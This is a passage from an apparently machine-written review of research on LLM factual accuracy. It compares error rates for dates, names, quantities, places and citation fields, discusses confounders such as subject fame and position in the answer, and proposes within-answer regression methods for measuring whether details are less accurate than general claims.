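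A separate set of results allows a rough check. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked six models to date events from Wikipedia's pages on the years 1750 to 2023, with 3,000 events at each level of detail. Suppose that a model has learnt either the full date of an event or only the year, and guesses the month when it has only the year. It then gets the month right for every full date it knows and for a twelfth of the rest:

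expected month accuracy = day accuracy + (year accuracy − day accuracy) / 12

For Llama 3.1, this gives 13.0 + (52.8 − 13.0)/12 = 16.3%.

| Model | Year | Month | Day | Expected month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.5% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.9% | 22.2% | 24.6% | 27.8% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 39.3% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 47.2% | 38.7% | 41.8% |
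| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

The expected figure is within two percentage points of the measured one for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, and about five points too low for Command R+. It is 14 points too low for Gemma 2, so that model must often have got the month right but not the day. In all six models, accuracy fell more from year to month than from month to day.

Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 were less accurate on months than on days, which would be impossible if both were scored from the same answer. Wallat and colleagues asked for the day, month and year in separate questions, so a model could give the right full date in one answer and the wrong month in another. Their program also had to read dates in many formats and may have handled some better than others. The check is therefore only approximate, and a tester who wants reliable figures for each level should derive them all from one answer.

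Of the three predicted patterns, the sudden drop fits dates best, as long as it can come at different levels for different facts. Averaged over many facts, these drops produce an uneven slope that is steepest between the year and the month. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a question counts as stopping at the year whether 15 of the 20 answers agreed on the month or only two did, and a gradual fall would look more like the first case. Ellinger and Groh's samples could settle this, because the share of answers agreeing at each finer level would show how quickly agreement disappears. None of these tests addresses the third prediction, that there is no general pattern across kinds of fact, because each one compares a fact only with coarser versions of itself.

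### Larger models

No comparable test of a leading 2026 model appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from long answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Goren and colleagues found that, for the same amount of information kept, making doubtful claims less specific left fewer errors than deleting those claims. This suggests that when the model got a detail wrong, a less specific version was often right, but it doesn't show how accurate the model was at each level of detail.

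Ellinger and colleagues tested a group of open models, including the large DeepSeek V3.2, on four sets of questions. They rated the correct answers on their Granuscore scale, where a higher score means a less specific answer. The average was 59 for questions the models got right and 46 for questions they got wrong. But the two groups contained different questions, and those with more specific answers may have been harder for other reasons, such as asking about more obscure subjects.

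If the trend from LFM to Gemma continues, a leading model would give stable full dates for nearly everyone on a list of famous people, and shortening its answers to the year would change little. A useful test would need more obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall over a third of the facts it had stored from little-viewed Wikipedia pages when it had to answer immediately, so there would be plenty of errors to study. For each error, a tester could check whether the model had lost the whole date or only the day and month.

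## Comparing names, dates, quantities and places

A ladder test compares a fact only with coarser versions of itself, so it can't show whether models get dates wrong more often than names, or details wrong more often than themes. To find that out, a tester has to compare different facts. But those facts also differ in how well known their subjects are and where models tend to mention them in an answer. Either difference can create a gap in accuracy that has nothing to do with specificity.

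### Error rates for four kinds of fact

In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of detail using a database of the same name, which links statements in Wikidata to the places in Wikipedia that support them. They drew 2,000 facts from it, 500 of each kind, and turned each into a short question such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" They put the questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without search or supplied documents. The table gives GPT-4o's results for facts in English, where it declined about 2.5% of the questions of each kind.

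| Kind of fact | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 63.4% | 34.2% |
| Relations (people and organisations) | 65.8% | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 80.9% | 16.5% |
| Places | 84.8% | 12.8% |

The 500 facts of each kind cover three groups of languages, so the English figures come from fewer, probably about 170 per kind. At that sample size, each error rate has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 percentage points. The difference between dates and relations could therefore be due to chance, as could the difference between quantities and places. But the gap between the two pairs is at least 15 points, which is too large to be explained by chance.

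This ranking doesn't match how specific the facts are. Elsewhere in the paper, Shen and colleagues list spouses, parents and children as relational facts, and elevations, areas and heights as quantities. A mother's name and a mountain's height in metres are both specific details, each with thousands or more possible answers, yet GPT-4o got relations wrong almost twice as often as quantities. The test also contains no general claims, so it can't show whether details are less accurate than general claims.

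The kinds of fact also describe different kinds of subject. For example, a mother's name is a fact about a person and an elevation is a fact about a mountain, and GPT-4o may have learnt more about the mountains in Wikidata than about the people. Its overall error rate rose from 22.4% in the first group of languages to 44.1% in the third, a difference as large as the one between dates and places.

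The order of difficulty differs in other tests, and dates are not always harder than places. On Ellinger and Groh's questions about famous people, Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate on dates than on places, while Gemma 4 31B was more accurate on places. Current leading models probably make fewer errors of every kind than GPT-4o did, and the order of difficulty could differ for them too.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. In 34% of them the model confused related people or things with similar names, in 28% it substituted one date for another, such as a death for a birth, and in 24% it distorted a number. Less precise answers would help more with distorted numbers than with substituted dates, because a distorted height may still be right to the nearest hundred metres, but a death usually falls in a different decade from a birth.

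### Questions with finer answers

Ellinger and colleagues studied 16,689 questions from four tests using their Granuscore scale, on which lower scores mean finer wording. The correct answers had finer wording for questions that the models got wrong than for questions they got right. The results also cover the wording of the questions and of the models' replies.

| Average Granuscore of | Model right | Model wrong | Model declined |
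|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| The correct answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| The model's reply | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

The researchers call the difference between the last two rows the granularity gap. It averages about 10 points when the model is right and 20 when it is wrong. They used the gap alone to predict which replies had failed and reached an AUC of 0.62. This means the prediction ranks a random failed reply as more likely to fail than a random correct one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

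That is a weak signal. The correct answer's score is 13.6 points lower when the model's reply is wrong than when it is right, while the reply's own score is only 3.6 points lower. The gap therefore mainly measures how fine a detail the question asked for.

Mixing four tests may also have produced part of the result. The models averaged 5.0% accuracy on FACTS Parametric, 7.8% on SimpleQA, 30.2% on SQuAD and 43.5% on TruthfulQA, and the tests with more specific answers were harder. Based on these averages and the size of each test, FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA accounted for about 39% of the failures but 10% of the successes. Failed questions would therefore have more specific correct answers on average, even if specificity made no difference within any one test.

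Ellinger and colleagues considered several other explanations, including question and answer length, word frequency and sentence complexity. None tracked accuracy as consistently as granularity. Their list doesn't include how well known each question's subject is, which is the most obvious alternative explanation.

### Error rates by topic

Some studies compare error rates by topic, which is even weaker evidence about the claims within an answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) checked by hand all 800 replies in 400 real conversations from 2023 between people and 25 models. They found errors in 31.4% of the replies. When they classified conversations by the first question, the topics with the highest error rates were mathematics and number problems, and dates, time and calendar information, at 60% each.

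Those figures suggest that numbers and dates are weak points, but a wrong sum is a calculation error, and a calendar question may also require calculation. A model can get both wrong and still remember when Kuhn's book came out. Ren and colleagues also counted replies that ignored or misread the request, and 157 of the 251 faulty replies contradicted a fact about the world.

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in 4,000 answers by one Arabic model with 9 billion parameters. History had the lowest share of answers containing an error, at 35.3%, even though it depends heavily on names and dates. The share was 46.4% for science, 47.5% for geography and 49.7% for Islamic knowledge.

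This study also marked the exact words that were wrong. One question asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. The model correctly named the chapter and the first verse but got a detail wrong, giving the second verse as 29 instead of 77. Of the 1,789 faulty answers, 22% contained more than one error.

Error counts alone can't show which kinds of detail are least reliable. In the history answers, 80% of the marked errors were wrong facts, such as a wrong person, date or place, rather than invented facts or faulty evidence. To turn that into an error rate, a tester would also need to know how many people, dates and places the model got right. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 dates wrong and 50 of 100 quantities wrong, most of its errors are dates, but its quantities are five times as likely to be wrong.

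The task can matter more than the kind of detail. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 older models on nine tasks, including biographies, summaries and computer code. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task. A tester who took general claims from summaries and specific details from another task could therefore find a large or small gap in accuracy, depending on the other task.

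### Names and numbers inside biographies

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, compared error rates for different types of word in 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the original FActScore study. Fact-checkers had already labelled the atomic claims in each biography, and the researchers mapped those labels back onto its words. If a biography gave the correct birth date but the wrong birthplace, the researchers marked the date as right and the place as wrong.

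| Type of word | Wrong |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |

Yeh and colleagues report that named entities, such as people, places and dates, were wrong nearly twice as often as other words, which had an error rate of 18.2%. At least part of this gap comes from words like "he" and "on", which the researchers counted as correct because they state no fact. Common nouns, which carry much of a biography's general content, were wrong slightly more often than proper nouns. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that details are less accurate than general claims.

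People's names had the lowest error rate of any named entity, at 13.4%. Yeh and colleagues think this is because each request already contained the person's name. Repeating a name from the question doesn't require recall, so testers should exclude details that the user supplied.

The error rate also rose within sentences, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. English sentences often begin with a person the reader already knows about and end with something new, such as a town or a prize. The rise could therefore come from the words' position or from their content.

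These figures come from general and specific words in the same set of answers, but they pool all 157 biographies. Biographies of obscure people contain more errors, so if they also contain a larger share of numbers, for example, pooling will make numbers look less reliable.

### Why two scores can't be subtracted

Tests of short questions and tests of long answers give very different scores, even for the same model. GPT-4o answered 74.9% of the English questions from FactNet correctly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked the same model for biographies and found support for 90.5% to 94.5% of the claims, depending on the length of the answer. Because these scores come from different kinds of tests, the gap of roughly 17 points between them is not a reliable measure of how much accuracy falls from general claims to details.

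Biographies are full of details, and their overall accuracy doesn't show whether those details are less accurate than the general claims. If half the claims are general and 98% accurate, and the other half are details and 86% accurate, the overall accuracy is 92% despite a 12-point gap. It would also be 92% if both kinds were 92% accurate.

The two tests also differ in who chooses the facts. A tester who asks for a birth date gets one even if the model's confidence in it is low, but a model writing a biography can leave the date out. Testers may also look for questions that models often get wrong. *HalluScore* (2026) uses Arabic questions that are likely to mislead models, and three of the models it tested, including OpenAI's o3, made factual errors on more than 80% of them. That rate doesn't measure how often those models are wrong about details they include without being asked.

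Finally, the two tests used different rules to mark claims. Shen and colleagues compared each answer with one value in Wikidata, while Zhao and colleagues accepted support from Wikipedia or a Google search. The choice of source can greatly affect the results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that when researchers rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers. That drop is larger than the 17-point gap from the subtraction.

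The same objections apply to comparing a recent model's score on SimpleQA with its score for long answers. To measure the gap in accuracy between general claims and specific details, a tester needs to take both from the same answers and check them by the same rules.

### A gap made by the choice of subjects

The mix of subjects can create an accuracy gap between general claims and details even when specificity makes no difference. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 general claims and 1,000 details from answers about famous and obscure people. Both kinds of claim are 95% accurate for famous people and 60% accurate for obscure people. If 80% of the general claims and 40% of the details are about famous people, the general claims will be 88% accurate overall and the details 74%.

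| | About famous people | About obscure people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claims | 800, of which 760 right | 200, of which 120 right | 88% |
| Details | 400, of which 380 right | 600, of which 360 right | 74% |

The overall 14-point gap comes entirely from the mix of subjects. Fame is a confounder, meaning that it is linked to both the kind of claim and its accuracy. It affects accuracy because models recall rare facts less reliably.

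The same problem can hide a real gap. Suppose details are now 10 points less accurate than general claims in both groups, at 85% for famous people and 50% for lesser-known people. A model that tends to omit details it is likely to get wrong might give them mostly about famous people, so that 80% of the details but only half of the general claims concern famous people. General claims then average 77.5% accuracy and details 78%.

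Comparing general claims with details within each answer, then averaging the differences, controls for people's fame better than measuring accuracy separately for famous and obscure people. If an answer is about one person, that person's fame can't explain why its themes are right and its dates are wrong. Splitting people into two groups is a cruder control because fame is a matter of degree.

The subject can change from one claim to the next within an answer. Zhao and colleagues mention a biography of Lanny Flaherty that also states who directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*. The film is much better known than Flaherty, so that claim is easier to get right than you would expect of a claim in his biography. A tester still needs to measure how well known each fact is.

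### Place in the answer and length

Position still affects accuracy when claims are compared within one answer. In the biographies Zhao and colleagues studied, 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence had support, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. A first sentence often gives a nationality and a profession, but it may also give a full date of birth. Details there seem very reliable, probably because they appear so often in training data.

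Min and colleagues suggested that early mistakes cause later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed the facts in the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue. For example, they replaced Harrison Ford's correct birth date, 13 July 1942, with 14 July 1943. The changes cut the first sentence's accuracy from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the second sentence's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than it was without the changes. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but this effect soon disappeared.

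They also tested whether models make more mistakes simply because they have already written a lot. They asked models for 200 words on a person's career after a section on the person's early life, and varied the length of the early-life section. Accuracy on the career section was 92.5% when the early-life section was about 100 words long and 92.3% when it was about 400.

They favor the explanation that a model runs out of facts it can state reliably. They compared answers that spent 400 words on one topic with answers that split 400 words evenly between two of the same topics. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% at 400 words per topic and 88.3% at 200. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains.

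This also explains why longer biographies are less accurate. Accuracy was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If each longer biography is as accurate as the shorter one up to the same length, and has the same number of claims per word, then the second 100 words are 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9% accurate and the next 300 are (5 × 90.5 − 2 × 92.2)/3 = 89.4% accurate. Accuracy would therefore drop after the first 100 words and then stay almost level.

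Longer text isn't always more specific, though. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was chief justice of a high court from February 2010 to October 2011. In a 200-word version, it gave only a year for his appointment, 2009, which Zhao and colleagues marked as wrong.

Other studies find different effects of position. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in errors towards the end of long answers. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of image captions, errors were more common in the middle of a caption than in the first sentence or after the sixth. The suggested reason is that captions open and close with general remarks and put the details in between. If so, specificity explains the effect of position in these captions. But captions describe a picture the model is given, so the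 result may not apply to facts a model has to recall.

Answer length needs particular care when a study grades whole answers as right or wrong, because a longer answer contains more claims and so has more chances to go wrong, as Bekhouche and colleagues point out. In HalluTruthQA-4K, 20% of answers with at most five words contained an error, compared with 59% of those with 16 to 30 words, 51% of those with 31 to 60, and 56% of those with more than 60. The rate doesn't rise steadily with length, so length isn't the only influence. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone is a good predictor of error.

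### A regression with a term for each answer

A regression can compare claims within answers and allow for position and fame at the same time. Suppose p is the probability that claim j in answer i is right. A suitable model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × detail + c × position + d × log(frequency)

p/(1 − p) is the odds of being right, so a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The term aᵢ is a separate baseline for each answer and accounts for whatever the answer's claims share, including the main subject and the model that wrote the answer. "Detail" is 1 for a detail and 0 for a general claim. "Frequency" is how often the fact appears in the training text or, when that text isn't public, a substitute such as page views.

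The number of interest is b. If b is −0.69, a detail has half the odds of being right that a comparable general claim has. If the general claim is 95% likely to be right, the detail is about 90% likely to be right, and if the general claim is 60% likely, the detail is about 43% likely. Because the same b can mean a small or large drop in accuracy, a study should also report the gap in percentage points.

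To compare kinds of detail, the tester can replace the single "detail" term with separate terms for names, dates, quantities and places, each compared with general claims. The tester should also record how specific each detail is, since a year and a full date both count as dates. Accuracy changes little after the first sentence, so it is better to treat position as categories (first sentence, second sentence, later) than as a linear trend.

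When there are hundreds of answers with only a few claims each, estimating every baseline separately tends to exaggerate b. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by using only the differences within answers. The simplest case has 200 answers, each with one general claim and one detail.

| | Detail right | Detail wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General claim right | 150 | 30 |
| General claim wrong | 10 | 10 |

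The estimated odds ratio depends only on the 40 answers in which one claim is right and the other wrong. The detail is right in 10 of these and the general claim in 30, so details have a third of the odds of being right that general claims have. Across all answers, general claims are 90% accurate and details 80%.

The method therefore discards every answer whose claims are all right or all wrong. With an accurate model, this can remove much of the data. If each of 30 claims has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 40% of answers contain no error. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents, only 16 of 95 groups had the necessary variation. A linear regression with a baseline for each answer is a useful second check because it keeps all the answers and gives the gap directly in percentage points.

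Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so treating 30 claims about one person as 30 independent pieces of evidence makes the result look too certain. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of Korean commentary on the board game Go, shows how much this can matter. One comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.67) when the researchers treated sentences as independent. Grouping the sentences by video gave 0.66 (0.48 to 0.91). Grouping them by channel, with only seven channels, widened the interval to 0.26 to 1.66, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

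Resampling by answer is a simple way to get reliable confidence intervals. The tester draws answers at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many answers as the original, keeping all the claims in each drawn answer. The tester then refits the regression, repeats the process many times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses this approach for a different question, with a baseline for each group and 200 resamples. If several answers are about the same person, the tester should resample by person instead.

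### Which gap to report

Adding controls doesn't always improve a comparison. A fine detail is usually rarer than a general claim about the same subject, and if Zhao and colleagues are right, models tend to state less certain facts later in an answer. Rarity and late position may be two reasons details are wrong. A regression that holds both fixed estimates only the additional effect of specificity, which could be close to zero even when details are much less accurate than general claims.

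A reader deciding whether to trust a page number needs the gap within answers measured without controls for rarity and position, because real answers contain details that are both rare and late in the text. A researcher trying to explain the errors needs the gap both with and without those controls. If it is 12 points without them and 2 points with them, most of the gap is linked to rarity and position. The simple gap between all general claims and all details is the least useful of the three measures, because it also depends on which subjects the tester chose.

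No published study appears to have run this analysis in full. The biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled are a good start, with 18,785 labelled words and phrases in a known order. Someone would still have to rate how specific each claim is and how well known the fact is. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a larger source of labels for names and other specific items in long answers, with 2,000 prompts in its main test set. Those labels would allow comparisons between kinds of detail, but they don't cover general claims, which a tester would have to extract and check separately.

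## Checking references, page numbers and summaries of sources

References are useful for comparing the accuracy of different details within one answer. The title, authors, year and page numbers all describe the same work, so the work's fame can't explain why a model gets the year right and the pages wrong. Databases also record the correct value of nearly every field, so checkers have less to dispute.

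A reference is a bundle of claims, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Suppose an answer states that, for Kuhn, the world changes when paradigms do, and cites page 111 of the 1970 edition from the University of Chicago Press. A checker has four questions to settle, in this order:

1. Does the work exist?
2. Are its author, title, year, publisher and other details right?
3. Does it support the statement?
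4. Does it do so on the page given?

The book exists, its bibliographic details are right, and the words about the world changing appear on page 111. But Kuhn hedges them, as the first section explained, so it is doubtful that the book supports the statement. Someone who checked only the bibliographic details would have missed this.

### Works that don't exist

Early chatbots often cited works that did not exist. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 works cited (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Only 2% of the invented articles named an invented journal, so a reader who recognised the journal could easily have taken the article for real.

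Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference without searching the web. They also asked for an identifier, such as a DOI, a code that leads to a paper's online record. The table shows how many of the 24,518 responses passed each of three checks.

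| Check | Passed, out of those that passed the check above | Passed, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| The title belongs to a real paper | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| The identifier leads to that paper | 72.0% | 30.9% |
| The journal, year and listed authors are all right | 48.3% | 14.9% |

In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in four indexes. This doesn't show that models have become worse since GPT-4, because the 26 models include small and old ones, and they had to find a reference for a passage chosen by someone else, while Walters and Wilder's chatbots could cite any source. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. The five models released in 2026 did better than the whole group, inventing 35.3% of their references and getting 31.8% right in every bibliographic field.

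Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, invented 13.0%. A model that often declines can therefore have a low rate of invention per response but a higher rate among the references a reader sees.

### Errors in each field

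Two other studies tested systems that could search. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for full references in BibTeX, a standard format for storing them. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT-5 each of 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment five times and checked its 2,736 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. ChatGPT-5 could search the web, but the researchers did not record when it did.

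The table shows how often each field was wrong. The figures for GPT-4 cover only references to real works, and those for the 26 models cover only references whose identifier led to the right paper.

| Field | GPT-4 (Walters and Wilder) | 26 models (Topaz and colleagues) | Three models with search (Rao and Callison-Burch) | ChatGPT-5 (Bernstein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 3% | – | 19.4% | 30.7% |
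| Authors | 6% | 48.3% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Journal or other venue | 4% | 2.9% | 12.4% | 18.9% |
| Year | 16% | 4.2% | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| Volume | 13% (with issue and pages) | – | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| Pages | see volume | – | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Identifier | – | – | 24.5% | 37.3% |

The rates depend heavily on each study's rules, so only comparisons within a column mean much, and even those need care. The 26 models were less accurate on authors than on any other field, while the three models with search were more accurate on authors than on anything except the type of entry. Topaz and colleagues marked an author list as right only if every name given matched the real list in order, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname, which they had already supplied in their question. When they required every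 surname to match, accuracy on authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

A list of authors also contains several claims, so it has more chances to go wrong than a single name. But that alone wouldn't explain why so many of the errors come after the first name. Short citations often give only the first author, so a model has probably seen that name linked to the paper much more often than the others. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also reports that when models wrote computer science references from memory, authors were the least accurate field for every model it covers.

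The marking rule also matters for titles. Bernstein and colleagues counted any difference from the PubMed record as an error, and they found that ChatGPT-5 often shortened titles or blended two similar ones. A shortened title may still lead a reader to the right paper, but an identifier with one wrong digit can lead somewhere else. One of the 26 models gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

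In the two studies with search, the year was wrong least often of the numbers in a reference, followed by the volume, the pages and the identifier. You would expect roughly this order if models make fewer errors on numbers that are easier to guess and that people repeat more often. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 36.2% of GPT-4o's references to real journal articles had the wrong DOI and 14.9% had a wrong author list. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model supplied DOIs for 12 of 50 publications, all of them wrong. When a record required a full date, the model usually gave 1 January of the publication year. It may well have learned the year, but adding a day and month to fit the format made the date more specific and probably false.

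Some of these errors are omissions. In the BibTeX test, issue numbers had the lowest accuracy, at 72.0%, but in 24.9% of cases the model left the number out. When it gave one, the number was right 96% of the time (72.0/75.1). Excluding omissions also raises DOI accuracy, from 75.5% to 90%. A missing issue number is inconvenient but not misleading, so a study of trust should count omissions separately.

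Errors also come in groups. In the BibTeX test, when the entry type, author or year was wrong, the venue and DOI were also wrong in 74% to 91% of cases, which suggests that the model had described a different paper. Other errors affected only one field. Errors were also grouped by answer. ChatGPT-5 got every field right in 49.3% of its references. If errors in different references were independent, an answer with eight references, the median number, would be entirely right about 0.4% of the time, but 8% of the answers were entirely right.

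### Page numbers

Rao and Callison-Burch chose three kinds of papers to see how much search could make up for what a model hadn't learnt. The popular papers were among the most cited of 2010 to 2022. The rarely cited ones were in the bottom quarter by citations for their journal or conference. The recent ones dated from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended.

| Papers | Year right | Pages right | Gap |
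|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 points |
| Rarely cited | 88.3% | 74.9% | 13.4 points |
| Recent | 67.0% | 41.4% | 25.6 points |

The gap in accuracy between years and page numbers is nearly five times as large for recent papers as for popular ones. Both details come from the same references, so the choice of papers can't explain the gap. This makes it better evidence than most comparisons between kinds of detail, though omitted page numbers may account for part of the gap. Page numbers aren't always unreliable, however. The models gave the right pages for famous papers more often than they gave the right year for obscure ones.

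The models could use search throughout and did so for more than 97% of the recent papers. It helped some models much more than others. Across all fields, Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.4% of the time on recent papers, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%.

These figures are about the range of pages an article fills, such as 111–135. A reference can have the right range but give the wrong page for a particular sentence. Databases list page ranges, but the page of a single sentence appears only in the work itself and in works that quote it. The sentence's page should therefore be harder for a model to recall from memory, but tests of page ranges can't show how much harder. They provide only indirect evidence about the page number in the Kuhn example.

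### Whether the source supports the claim

A completely accurate reference can still be cited for a claim that the source doesn't support. Bernstein and colleagues did not check for this, so they describe their 49.3% as an upper limit on the share of references a doctor could rely on.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did check this in *HALLUHARD*, using 950 opening questions that they wrote or collected. Legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines had 250 questions each, and computer programming had 200. For each question, a second model read the reply and asked two follow-up questions, making a three-turn conversation. They instructed the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

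For the first three subjects, a program checked up to five claims from each reply, using 100 conversations per subject:

1. It extracted a claim together with the source cited for it.
2. It searched the web, up to five times, for that source and other evidence.
3. It downloaded the full text, including PDF files, and selected the most relevant passages.
4. It decided whether the source existed as described and whether the source supported the claim.

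The program counted a claim as a hallucination if its reference was wrong or didn't support it. Its main advance on SAFE is that it checks full texts, while SAFE uses only the short extracts shown in search results. On more than 120 claims that two postgraduates had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. For programming, it instead marked a whole reply as faulty if the reply used a software package or function that didn't exist.

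Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2, when set to reason before answering, averaged 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

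For questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting that from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose cited source was real and correctly described but didn't support them. The last column divides this share by the number of claims with sound references.

| Model | Reference wrong | Hallucination of either kind | Unsupported claims among those with sound references |
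|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 24% |

With search, both models nearly always found a real source. But even when the reference was sound, the source did not support about half of GPT-5.2's claims and a quarter of Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because papers' titles appear all over the web, while their detailed content appears only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The two models may also differ because Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often.

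A true claim counts as a hallucination in these rates if the cited source doesn't contain it, so the rates don't measure how often the claims were false. The questions were also meant to be hard, and half of the questions about research came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply also reappeared later in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues found almost no such effect when they planted errors at the start of a biography. A follow-up question may lead the model to reuse a source, whereas the next section of a biography covers new facts.

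One failed claim in the study was about SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The model cited the right paper, with the right details, but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers don't change over time. The error was in a general claim, the description of what the work is about.

### When the names and numbers are right

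When an AI model answers a question about a set of documents, it can copy names, dates and quantities from them. It also has to summarize the documents as a whole, and they may not contain a sentence it can copy to do this. The general claims in such answers could therefore be less accurate than the details.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found errors of this kind when they tested AI tools on a reporter's task. They gathered 300 documents (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers) about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers, while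 the other tools gave 15 each.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. (The paper reports 6 of 15 answers for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, but its study design implies that these counts are swapped.) Answers with errors usually had several, and the total was about 36, based on the averages for each tool.

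Most of those errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support, and few were invented people or wrong numbers. The unsupported interpretations took two main forms. The tools described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, for example by stating that an article was for general readers. They also presented opinions as facts, for example by stating that TikTok was dangerous when this was a senator's view. In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

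This study is the best evidence here against a general fall in accuracy from gist to detail, but it is small, covers one topic, and had one person label all the answers. It counts errors but not the correct claims of each kind, so it doesn't give error rates. The answers probably contained more names and numbers than interpretations, in which case the difference in error rates would be even larger than the counts suggest. Some details were also wrong, including several invented quotations.

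The most specific question asked for particular testimony and data from named court cases. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors every time they answered it, however many documents they had. It was only one of five questions but accounted for 5 of their 10 faulty answers. A question that asks for details can therefore produce more errors, even if most of the errors are in the interpretation.

### Recalled or copied, familiar or new

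The relative accuracy of general claims and details seems to depend on whether the model recalls the details from training or copies them from a document, and on whether many people have already written down the general claim or the model has to synthesize it. The table shows the results to expect, based on the evidence so far.

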